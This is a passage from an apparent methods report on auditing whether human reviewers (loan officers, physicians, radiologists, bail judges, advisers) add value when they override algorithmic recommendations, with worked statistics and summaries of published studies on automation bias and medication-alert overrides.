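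*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) included such a comparison group. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants, chosen at random, had access to AI advice, which was nearly always wrong.

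In the second study, participants without AI answered 28 percent of questions correctly, and those who could consult it answered 10 percent correctly. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 17 percent without AI to 1 percent with it. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised accuracy to 33 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. In the final study, the advice appeared automatically. When no money was at stake, the share of declined questions fell from 35 percent without AI to 1 percent with it.

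These results show that wrong advice can lead people to give wrong answers when they would otherwise have answered correctly or admitted they didn't know. They are a poor guide to how often professionals accept errors, because people answering film trivia have little evidence to check the advice against, while a loan officer has a file.

Planting errors also raises the error rate that reviewers see. Suppose the lender's predictor is wrong in 2 percent of cases. Adding 50 planted errors to 1,000 ordinary cases raises the number of errors from 20 to 70, and the error rate from 2 to 6.7 percent. Officers who notice may check more carefully or trust the predictor less, so the test would overstate the share of errors they normally catch. Spreading the 50 errors over 5,000 cases reduces this problem but takes longer.

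Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. In the image study, people were right only about half the time on images the model got wrong, even without seeing its prediction. An auditor who plants errors in easy cases will not test the cases that both people and the model find hard. Copying the predictor's real past mistakes makes the test more realistic.

Studies of naturally occurring errors have had mixed results on how well people catch them. Lee and colleagues cite De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Lee and colleagues also cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

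Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 79 to 96 percent, so the reviewer could be missing anywhere from one error in 25 to one in five. Catching 450 of 500 would narrow the interval to between 87 and 92 percent, but planting that many errors would make the predictor look far less reliable unless the caseload were very large.

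### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Some institutions can use existing records to estimate how much a predictor's recommendations influence decisions. The lender's predictor recommends refusal when the estimated probability of default exceeds 15 percent. An applicant at 15.1 percent is hardly riskier than one at 14.9 percent, but the predictor recommends refusing only the first. A sudden jump in refusals at the cut-off therefore suggests that the recommendation influences officers.

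Suppose officers refuse 20 percent of applicants with predicted risks between 13 and 15 percent, and 50 percent of those between 15 and 17 percent. Some of the 30-point difference reflects the higher risk in the second group. If refusals rise by 3 points for each extra point of risk on both sides of the 15 percent cut-off, the refusal rate is about 23 percent just below it and 47 percent just above it, so the estimated effect is 24 points.

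This estimate compares a recommendation to refuse with a recommendation to grant, so it does not show what officers would do with no recommendation. If officers also see the exact probability, the estimate excludes any influence from that number, because it hardly changes at the cut-off. The estimate is also weak evidence about applicants with a predicted risk of 2 or 40 percent, for whom the officers' own evidence may be much clearer.

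The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at the cut-off. If loans above it also require a manager's signature, officers may refuse them to avoid the paperwork. Officers may also be able to move applicants below the cut-off, for example by re-entering an applicant's income until the prediction falls to 14.9 percent. An unusually large number of applications just below 15 percent would be a warning sign of this.

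The jump can differ between groups of applicants. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Albright of a Kentucky reform that used a risk score to set a default bail recommendation. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A lender should therefore estimate the jump separately for each group, although each estimate will be less precise because it is based on fewer applications near the cut-off.

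## Testing whether disagreements add information

A loan officer can decide independently of an algorithm's predictions and still make worse decisions than the algorithm would. To find out whether a reviewer's disagreements with the algorithm help, an auditor has to compare them with what happened afterwards.

Suppose a predictor is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and three reviewers each disagree with it on 150. One reviewer picks those cases at random. Because the predictor is wrong on a tenth of cases, about 15 of this reviewer's disagreements correct an error and about 135 create one. The other two have some skill at choosing when to disagree.

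| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors created | Divergences that are right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 135 | 10% | 78% |
| Partly skilled | 40 | 110 | 27% | 83% |
| Highly skilled | 90 | 60 | 60% | 93% |

All three reviewers agree with the predictor on 85 percent of cases, but only the highly skilled reviewer is more accurate than the predictor. The partly skilled reviewer does much better than chance at spotting the predictor's errors, yet the institution would have been better off following the predictor every time.

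### The break-even point

When two sides diverge on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If a reviewer diverges on a share $D$ of cases and is right in a share $h$ of those divergences, the reviewer's accuracy differs from the predictor's by

$$Dh - D(1-h) = D(2h-1)$$

The reviewer therefore leaves accuracy unchanged when half of the divergences are right, however accurate the predictor is. Getting half right is harder when the predictor is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct. If the predictor is right 98 percent of the time, it makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, so a reviewer who diverges on more than 40 cases must lower accuracy. This is one of the few situations in which the divergence rate alone can show that a reviewer is making decisions less accurate.

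The estimate of $h$ is often imprecise because it uses only the divergences. For the highly skilled reviewer, 90 right out of 150 gives a 95 percent interval of about 52 to 67 percent, which barely excludes the break-even point. With 18 right out of 30, the interval would run from 42 to 75 percent.

Errors rarely cost the same in both directions. If a right divergence gains an amount $g$ and a wrong one loses an amount $l$, the break-even share is

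$$h^* = \frac{l}{g+l}$$

Suppose the lender loses $1,700 when a borrower defaults and forgoes $300 of profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. These costs match its 15 percent cut-off, because 300/(300 + 1,700) is 15 percent. When the officer refuses an applicant against a recommendation to grant, a right decision saves $1,700 and a wrong one forgoes $300, so these refusals break even if 15 percent of the applicants would have defaulted. When the officer grants a loan against a recommendation to refuse, a right decision earns $300 and a wrong one loses $1,700, so these loans break even if 85 percent of the borrowers repay.

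The lender's officer made 40 such refusals and 60 such grants. The refusals save money if more than 6 of the 40 applicants would have defaulted, while the grants make money only if more than 51 of the 60 borrowers repay. An auditor who applied the 50 percent rule to both would be too harsh on the refusals and too lenient on the grants.

### ExpertTest

A reviewer can do better than the random reviewer without knowing anything that the predictor's data leave out. Predictors tend to make many of their mistakes near the cut-off, so a reviewer who disagreed only on borderline cases could use the score alone to correct more errors than the random reviewer. To rule this out, an auditor needs to compare cases that the predictor does not distinguish.

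ExpertTest, the method that Alur and colleagues developed for their bleeding study, does this. Its null hypothesis is that once the predictor's inputs $X$ are fixed, the reviewer's decision $R$ and the outcome $Y$ are unrelated:

$$H_0: \; Y \perp R \mid X$$

In the hospital, this would mean that among patients with the same nine inputs, those physicians admitted were no more likely to have an adverse outcome than those they did not admit. The test has four steps.

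1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the real decisions on these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each case gets the decision the other received. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and find the share of repetitions with fewer errors than the real decisions, breaking ties at random. This share is approximately the p-value.

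If the null hypothesis is true and the inputs match exactly, the real arrangement of decisions is no more likely than any swapped one, so it should rarely have fewer errors than almost all the swapped ones.

Most swaps leave the number of errors unchanged, because physicians made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. A pair is informative only if physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. If they admitted the one who had the adverse outcome, a swap turns two correct decisions into one missed case and one needless admission. Because the swap always creates one error of each kind, the result doesn't depend on how much worse one kind is than the other.

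Alur and colleagues ran the test with 1,000 repetitions and different numbers of pairs.

| Pairs | Informative pairs | Informative pairs the physicians got right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

All the pairs had identical inputs, except for 265 in the largest run. In the run with 1,000 pairs, physicians made the right distinction in 42 of the 44 informative pairs. Flipping a fair coin would get at least 42 of 44 right less than once in ten billion attempts. This is strong evidence that the physicians had extra information, but not that they had much of it, because the other 956 pairs gave no information either way.

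Physicians could not have produced this result by copying the predictor's score. The predictor gives identical cases the same score, so a physician who copied it would treat both patients in a pair the same way, and swapping the two decisions would change nothing. The test therefore works even if the physicians saw the score.

A more serious worry is that some admitted patients may be counted as having adverse outcomes partly because they were in hospital, since a patient at home cannot have an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist usually decides on the procedure, not the emergency physician who admitted the patient. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

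### Imperfect matches

The test can mislead if the paired cases differ. Suppose an auditor pairs a loan applicant who has missed one payment with another who has missed three. An officer who reads only the application form may grant the first loan and refuse the second, and swapping those decisions would tend to add errors. The officer would then wrongly appear to have private information.

Alur and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis at significance level $\alpha$, with $L$ pairs and $K$ repetitions:

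$$\alpha + \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^L\right] + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

If the null hypothesis is true and a pair has identical inputs, each of the two possible arrangements of its decisions has a probability of one half. If the inputs differ, one arrangement may be more likely, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest departure from one half in any pair. If all matches are exact, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the middle term disappears. With 500 pairs, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 adds about 5 percentage points to the limit, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 adds 39.

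An auditor who uses more pairs gets a more sensitive test but usually has to accept worse matches. Alur and colleagues could find 1,000 identical pairs because the bleeding score has only nine inputs. A lender whose predictor uses 200 inputs might find none. The lender could instead fit one model that predicts default from the inputs alone and another that also uses the officer's decision, then compare the two on new cases. Alur and colleagues suggest this as a complement to their test, but note that most such models don't give an equally interpretable p-value.

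The lender could also match applicants on the predictor's score alone, which is much easier. A positive result would then mean only that officers add information beyond the score. They might have private information, or they might use the form better than the predictor does.

### Cases an algorithm cannot tell apart

No two chest X-rays are identical, so the original test is of little use for medical images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with groups of cases that a chosen class of models cannot tell apart. A group $S$ qualifies if, for every model $f$ in the class,

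$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is now a small tolerance instead of a significance level. In other words, no model's predictions have more than a weak linear relationship with the outcome inside the group. If a person's judgements do track the outcome there, that person is contributing something the models are not.

The method also gives a lower bound on how much a person's judgements can improve predictions. If $c$ is the covariance between the person's judgements and the outcomes within a group, a straight line fitted to those judgements has a mean squared error at least $4c^2 - 2\alpha$ lower than that of any model in the class, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. An institution can therefore use people's judgements in the groups where they help and ignore them elsewhere.

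The main experiment tested eight leading algorithms and three radiologists on detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 chest X-rays. Across all the images, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But in a group of 148 images (29.6 percent), every algorithm predicted a collapse. In that group, the three radiologists correctly cleared 43, 48 and 19 percent of the patients without a collapse, while the algorithms cleared none.

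The radiologists also missed some real collapses that the algorithms caught. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not. These counts are enough to apply the break-even rule.

| | Times diverged from the algorithms | Right | Wrong | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | – | – | – | 71.6% |
| Radiologist 1 | 35 | 18 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Radiologist 2 | 49 | 20 | 29 | 65.5% |
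| Radiologist 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 72.3% |

If the radiologists had disagreed with the algorithm at random, they would have been right in 28 percent of their disagreements. All three did better than that, but Radiologist 2 still lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points, and Radiologists 1 and 3 left it almost unchanged. If missing a collapse is worse than a false alarm, Radiologists 1 and 3 may have done harm too.

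The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their contribution came from reading the images differently from the algorithm. A better algorithm might make that contribution redundant. The answers counted as correct were the majority verdicts of five other radiologists who read the same images, so the scoring may have favoured people with similar training and habits.

A second experiment reduced the first of these concerns by testing people against a much larger class of models. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm reached 72.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.3 percent for the best set of participants. Still, people's guesses helped predict success within every subset of photographs that decision trees with up to five levels could not usefully divide.

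### Advice that changes the outcome

*Discretion in the Loop* sets a higher standard for expertise because a college adviser's recommendation is supposed to change a student's results, whereas a radiologist's opinion does not change whether a lung has collapsed. The adviser's action must improve the outcome, the adviser must choose it using information the algorithm lacked, and that information must make the action more effective. For example, an adviser might learn that a student cannot walk far and suggest classes in nearby rooms.

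Records of actions and outcomes cannot establish that an action is expertly targeted, even with unlimited data. *Discretion in the Loop* proves this by constructing two causal models that generate the same records, although the action is expertly targeted in only one of them. Expert targeting still requires a relationship between the action and the outcome, unless effects cancel exactly, so that relationship is worth testing for.

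The study covered 424 students at Georgia State University and 3,507 meetings with advisers, who logged 20 kinds of action. It paired students with similar background data and tested whether each action was related to high grades that term or to staying enrolled. It tested for negative relationships as well as positive ones, because advisers may give the most help to students in trouble, who often do badly even if the help works.

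Five kinds of action were still significantly associated with student outcomes after a correction for multiple testing. Developing a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a schedule with staying enrolled. Scheduling an appointment, correcting a schedule and discussing problems with degree progress were all associated with lower grades. These five made up 67 percent of the actions logged, and the study describes them as "potentially" expertly targeted.

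That figure is a poor guide to how many individual actions were well judged, because it counts every action of a kind that passed the test. A kind of action could also pass for other reasons. Students who plan to return next term may be more likely to ask for a schedule, which would link schedule advice to enrolment even if the advice made no difference. The researchers looked for evidence of targeting in the advisers' notes, which describe students' money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. The notes make it more plausible that advisers used such information, but they can't show what would have happened without the advice.

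### When outcomes are missing

All these methods need outcomes, so selective labels are an obstacle. The lender can find out whether the 60 borrowers the predictor would have refused repaid, but it will never know whether the 40 applicants the officer refused would have defaulted.

Researchers can't safely assume that those 40 would have defaulted as often as borrowers with similar scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that if decision-makers act on information missing from the data, the people they turn down differ from the people they accept, even when their records match. Assuming equal default rates also takes for granted that the officer knew nothing beyond the score, which is what the test is supposed to check.

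The most cautious alternative is to calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose 54 of the 60 borrowers repaid, earning $16,200, and the other 6 defaulted, losing $10,200, for a net gain of $6,000. Refusing the 40 other applicants cost $12,000 if all of them would have repaid, and saved $68,000 if all would have defaulted. The overall effect of the officer's divergences was therefore between −$6,000 and +$74,000. These bounds don't settle whether the officer helped, but the divergences as a whole made money if more than 3 of the 40 refused applicants would have defaulted.

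If the lender assigns applications to officers at random, it can learn more by comparing strict and lenient officers. Suppose three officers have these results on the applications the predictor recommends granting.

| Officer | Share granted | Defaults among loans granted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 4.0% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5.0% |
| Lenient | 95% | 5.5% |

Random assignment gives the three officers similar applicants. The default rate among borrowers rises by 0.1 points for each extra point in the share granted, so extending the line to 100 percent suggests that 6 percent of all applicants would default. The strict officer's borrowers account for 3.2 of those 6 points. The other 2.8 points must come from the 20 percent of applicants the officer refused, which implies that 14 percent of them would have defaulted. This is just below the break-even default rate of 15 percent.

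This calculation depends on the line staying straight beyond 95 percent. That matters little if one officer grants nearly every application, but a lot if even the most lenient officer refuses many.

The lender could avoid extrapolating by granting a random sample of the loans its officers refuse. The officers would decide first, without knowing which refusals the lender would reverse, and the borrowers would get the usual terms. If 40 of 200 such borrowers defaulted, the estimated default rate among refused applicants would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 26 percent. At the costs given earlier, the lender would lose $20,000, and some borrowers would be left with debts they couldn't pay. A similar experiment would be hard to justify in a hospital, which would have to send home a random sample of the patients its physicians wanted to admit.

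### Bail judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses differences between strict and lenient judges to study bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall. The outcome was misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new offence.

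A judge may override the algorithm simply because they want to release more or fewer people. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, the comparison was with releasing the 80 percent whom the algorithm scored as least risky. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, so a judge could do better or worse only by ranking them differently.

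Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6.1 percentage points. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 points (standard error 0.5). The version published in 2025 also reports that 90 percent of judges did worse and 10 percent did better.

These results depend on how the researchers handled the missing outcomes. If they had used only the extreme assumptions that all detained defendants would have committed misconduct or that none would have, the share of underperforming judges could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. If they extrapolate no further than the most lenient judge, and assume the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the share is at least 87 percent. These bounds are tight because at least one judge usually released everyone at the lower risk scores.

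The comparison with chance is less certain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69 percent of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The standard error is 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half or close to 100 percent. The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 15.9 percent, and the result depends on an estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if all defendants had been released. That estimate has a standard error of 1.0 point, so the average judge may have done no worse than chance.

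Choosing at random whom to release also differs from overriding the algorithm at random, because it ignores the algorithm. The published averages imply that if the judges had overridden each kind of recommendation as often as they did, but at random, the misconduct rate would have been about 14.4 percent. This makes random overrides a slightly harder benchmark to beat than random release.

Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they performed. The better and worse judges also overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper. By contrast, a hiring study they cite, by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, found that managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires. A high override rate may therefore help an auditor identify poor decision-makers in some workplaces but not in others.

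The differences between judges were more than luck, since performance in the first half of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with performance in the second half, after an adjustment for statistical noise. Angelova and colleagues also built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded data, much as Goldberg did with psychologists. The worse judges did less well than their models, while the better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests that the better judges used valid information the data lacked.

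In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances when deciding whether to require money bail, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the "high-skill" group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so some of them probably did do worse.

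Judges in this setting also had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted less than five minutes. A physician who examines a patient or a loan officer who interviews an applicant may have much more to add.

### Better information and worse decisions

Reviewers can have valuable information and still decide badly because they give it too much weight, or because they misuse the data that the algorithm also has. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who sees two factors that affect an outcome, while the algorithm receives only one. The expert reduces each factor to "high" or "low", while the algorithm uses the exact value of its factor. The algorithm can be more accurate overall, even though the expert's predictions contain information that the algorithm cannot obtain.

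An institution in this position might do better to use the reviewer's opinion as another input to the prediction than to let the reviewer overrule it. The lender could record the officer's assessment of each applicant and test how much it improves predictions of default. This would keep what the officer learned in conversation and limit the damage from poor overrides.

Accuracy can also be the wrong standard. Physicians in the bleeding study were right for 55 percent of patients, while a rule of admitting only those with a score above 7 would have been right for 79 percent. For every 1,000 patients, that rule would have avoided about 350 needless admissions but sent home about 110 more people who went on to have an adverse outcome. Most hospitals would probably agree that missing one such patient is worse than about three needless admissions, and if so, the physicians' decisions were better.

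Reviewers may also have aims that the recorded outcome leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. For example, a physician may admit a frail patient because nobody can look after them at home. If the patient has no adverse outcome, the admission counts as an error, although the physician may have achieved what they intended.

Bail is an unusually good setting for avoiding this problem because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also checked whether the judges were pursuing other aims. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the share of underperforming judges rose from 90 to 91 percent. The less accurate judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial disparities.

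The study counted defendants as detained if they could not pay the bail a judge had set, so some of the apparent errors may reflect who could afford bail rather than whom the judge considered dangerous. In sentencing, judges may also consider punishment and deterrence, so a comparison based on reoffending alone could not distinguish a judge who predicts badly from one who has other aims.

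## Reading override rates in clinical decision support

A hospital might report that its doctors override about 90 percent of drug-safety warnings and agree with an X-ray tool on about 90 percent of scans. Equally careful doctors could produce both figures, because the override rate counts only the cases that the software flagged, while the agreement rate counts every scan. The figures therefore don't show that the doctors ignore the warnings or defer to the X-ray tool.

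### What each kind of tool records

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. What counts as agreement depends on the kind of tool.

| Tool | What it does | What counts as agreement | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | Stops a doctor who is entering an order and warns of a danger, such as an allergy | The doctor cancels or changes the order | Alerts shown |
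| Risk score | Puts a number in the patient's record | The decision and the score fall on the same side of a cut-off | Patients with a score |
| Image-reading tool | Marks or classifies a scan | The doctor reports the same finding | Scans, or individual marks |
| Language-model adviser | Comments in sentences on the diagnosis or treatment | The doctor's plan includes the advice, or part of it | Consultations, or individual recommendations |

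An alert log covers only the flagged column of the two-by-two table. It shows how many flagged orders the doctor changed ($a$) and how many went ahead ($c$), which gives an override rate of $c/(a+c)$. The log omits orders that triggered no alert, including harmful ones that the doctor and the software both let through. It also omits drugs that a doctor decided against before entering an order, so an auditor can't calculate raw agreement or kappa from the log.

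A single decision can also add several overrides to the total. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found that two hospitals in Riyadh had 324 alerts per 100 inpatient drug orders, compared with 39 per 100 outpatient orders. A doctor who sensibly made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could have to override several warnings about duplicate drugs.

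Agreement with a risk score can be measured for every patient who has one, but the rate changes with the cut-off, as it did in the bleeding study. Clinicians may also never look at the score, so a hospital needs to know who opened it before counting a different decision as an override. For image-reading tools, the agreement rate depends on whether it is counted per scan or per mark. If a tool marks five spots on a scan and the radiologist accepts one, they agree that the scan is abnormal but disagree about four of the marks.

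### Published override rates for medication alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Prescribers overrode 46.2 to 96.2 percent of alerts, and researchers judged 29.4 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. The review's results include an appropriateness figure for only 15 of the studies.

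Each research team wrote its own criteria, drawing on published guidelines and the experience of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Reviewers then read the patient's chart and checked whether the prescriber's reason for the override met the criteria. The most common reasons were that the prescriber would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Kappa between reviewers ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently but not that the criteria were right. Differences in criteria may explain some of the wide variation between studies. Reviewers judged 0 percent of drug-interaction alert overrides appropriate in one study of intensive care units and 84 percent in another.

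The 29.4 percent comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), a study of warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. At 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals, 584 prescribers triggered 4,120 of these alerts over three years and overrode 78.2 percent of them. Cho and colleagues sampled 300 overrides by prescribers who had each triggered more than 20 alerts, taking 200 from the 25 prescribers with the highest override rates. Reviewers could assess 289 of the 300 and judged 85 (29.4 percent) appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function was borderline or had dipped only temporarily.

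The Saudi hospitals had a higher override rate, but reviewers approved a far larger share of the overrides. Between June 2015 and December 2017, doctors there overrode 95.2 percent of 4.4 million alerts. Two pharmacists assessed 307 of the overrides and judged 79.5 percent appropriate. They sampled most types of alert about equally, so warnings about duplicate drugs made up only 12 percent of the sample, compared with 80 percent of all alerts.

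Weighting each alert type by its actual volume raises the share of appropriate overrides to about 87 percent, but that estimate depends mainly on 37 duplicate-drug alerts, of which doctors had appropriately overridden 32. The 95 percent interval for duplicate-drug alerts is 72 to 94 percent. In a pilot that the team used to develop its criteria, only 59 percent of 92 randomly chosen overrides were appropriate, so the result seems sensitive to the criteria or the choice of cases.

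The overall rate also barely reflects the most worrying overrides. Reviewers judged only 62 percent of drug-allergy overrides appropriate, and 43 percent of those involving newly recorded allergies. If doctors had heeded all 11,122 drug-allergy alerts they overrode during the study, the hospitals' overall override rate would have fallen by only a quarter of a percentage point.

### A perfect clinician who overrides 92 percent of alerts

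Suppose 1 percent of drug orders would cause harm, and an alert system has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent. Of 10,000 orders, 100 are harmful, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless orders. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, or 8.3 percent, are correct, so a clinician who never made a mistake would override the other 91.7 percent. The same clinician would agree with the system on 90 percent of all orders, which are the 90 harmful orders it flags and the 8,910 harmless orders it does not.

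Two careless clinicians could have similar override rates.

| Clinician | Alerts overridden | Overrides that are right | True alerts heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 91.7% | 100% | 90 of 90 |
| Overrides 91.7 percent of alerts at random | 91.7% | 91.7% | About 8 of 90 |
| Overrides every alert | 100% | 91.7% | 0 of 90 |

The clinician who overrides every alert is right 91.7 percent of the time, because most alerts are false. A high share of appropriate overrides is therefore weak evidence that anyone read the alerts. If about four in five alerts in the Saudi sample were unnecessary, doctors could have dismissed every one unread and still produced the 79.5 percent share of appropriate overrides.

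False alarms can't justify the Boston prescribers' override rate in the same way. Those with more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5 percent of them. If 29.4 percent of those overrides were appropriate, they rightly overrode about 27 percent of their alerts and wrongly overrode about 64 percent. Cho and colleagues did not assess the alerts that prescribers accepted, but even if all of those were false alarms, a perfect prescriber would have overridden no more than about 36 percent. This calculation assumes the reviewers judged correctly, and it excludes the 544 prescribers who triggered 20 alerts or fewer.

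### Telling judgement from habit

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as they become more frequent. A doctor with alert fatigue and a doctor who considers each alert carefully may both override nine alerts in ten, so an auditor needs evidence beyond the override rate to tell them apart.

Chart review is more informative if it includes the alerts a doctor accepted as well as those the doctor overrode. If the share of false alerts is the same in both groups, the doctor isn't telling false alerts from valid ones.

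Comparing prescribers can partly make up for missing data on accepted alerts. The 25 Boston prescribers with the highest override rates rejected 95 percent of alerts, and reviewers judged 28 percent of their overrides appropriate. For the others in the sample, the figures were 79 and 32 percent. If about 30 percent of alerts were false and this second group had accepted only valid ones, about 38 percent of its overrides should have been appropriate. The observed 32 percent suggests less skill than that at telling valid alerts from false ones, but with only 95 overrides from this group, the difference could be chance.

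The reasons doctors record for overrides give some evidence of how much attention they paid to the alerts. Doctors in the Saudi hospitals selected "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7 percent of overrides. They typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5 percent, and 68 percent of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". This looks like people clearing a screen as fast as possible. Missing reasons don't show whether an override was right, because a doctor can correctly override a useless alert without explaining why.

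Response time has a similar weakness. A doctor who dismisses a long, unfamiliar warning within a second can't have read it, but one who dismisses a repeat of yesterday's warning about the same patient just as fast may remember it and have good reason to reject it again. A long delay doesn't prove that the doctor thought about the alert, because the doctor may have been interrupted. The most useful comparison is between alerts that the same doctor is seeing for the first time. If the doctor spends as little time on a serious allergy warning as on a reminder to record a patient's height, habit is a more likely explanation than judgment.

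A higher override rate among prescribers who get more alerts can be a sign of fatigue, but the cause is hard to establish. In Boston, prescribers who triggered 20 alerts or fewer overrode 70 percent of them, while those who triggered more overrode 90.5 percent. Frequent alerts may have worn down the second group, or those prescribers may have treated more patients whose kidney problems they already knew well. Overriding can also cause more alerts, because a doctor who keeps prescribing a drug gets the same warning at each renewal, while one who switches to another drug doesn't.

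Cho and colleagues analysed Boston overrides by prescription type and found that about four in five were for renewals. Reviewers judged 36 percent of the renewal overrides appropriate, compared with 5 percent of those for new prescriptions, so repeated overrides were not always careless. A hospital could test for alert fatigue more directly by switching off low-value alerts for a random half of its doctors. If those doctors then heeded more of the remaining true alerts than their colleagues did, the extra alerts had probably been reducing attention.

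### Trials with right and wrong advice

As with planted errors, to judge a diagnostic tool we need to know how accurate doctors are with right advice, with wrong advice and with none. Suppose doctors diagnose 75 percent of cases correctly without advice, 90 percent with right advice and 40 percent with wrong advice. The tool's effect then depends on how often it is wrong. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the results would be as follows.

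| Share of advice that is wrong | Agreement with the tool | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 75% | 85% |
| 30% | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 65% |

From the top row to the bottom row, agreement falls by only 12 percentage points, but the tool goes from raising accuracy by 10 points to lowering it by 10. A trial in which half the advice is deliberately wrong will therefore make a mostly accurate tool look harmful, unless the trial reports results for right and wrong advice separately. A hospital can reweight those separate results by its own tool's error rate, as long as its doctors would respond to wrong advice in the same way when it is rarer.

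The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
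|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. A hospital that monitored how often its radiologists agreed with a mostly accurate tool might therefore not notice that the junior ones were much worse at catching the tool's errors. These figures don't include a baseline without suggestions.

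A simulated study of 223 health professionals included a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below the baseline. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability above 10 percent can't increase tenfold.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a way to help physicians reject bad advice. Seventty-two physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, as in the bottom row of the example. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the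 average of three other language models. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning.

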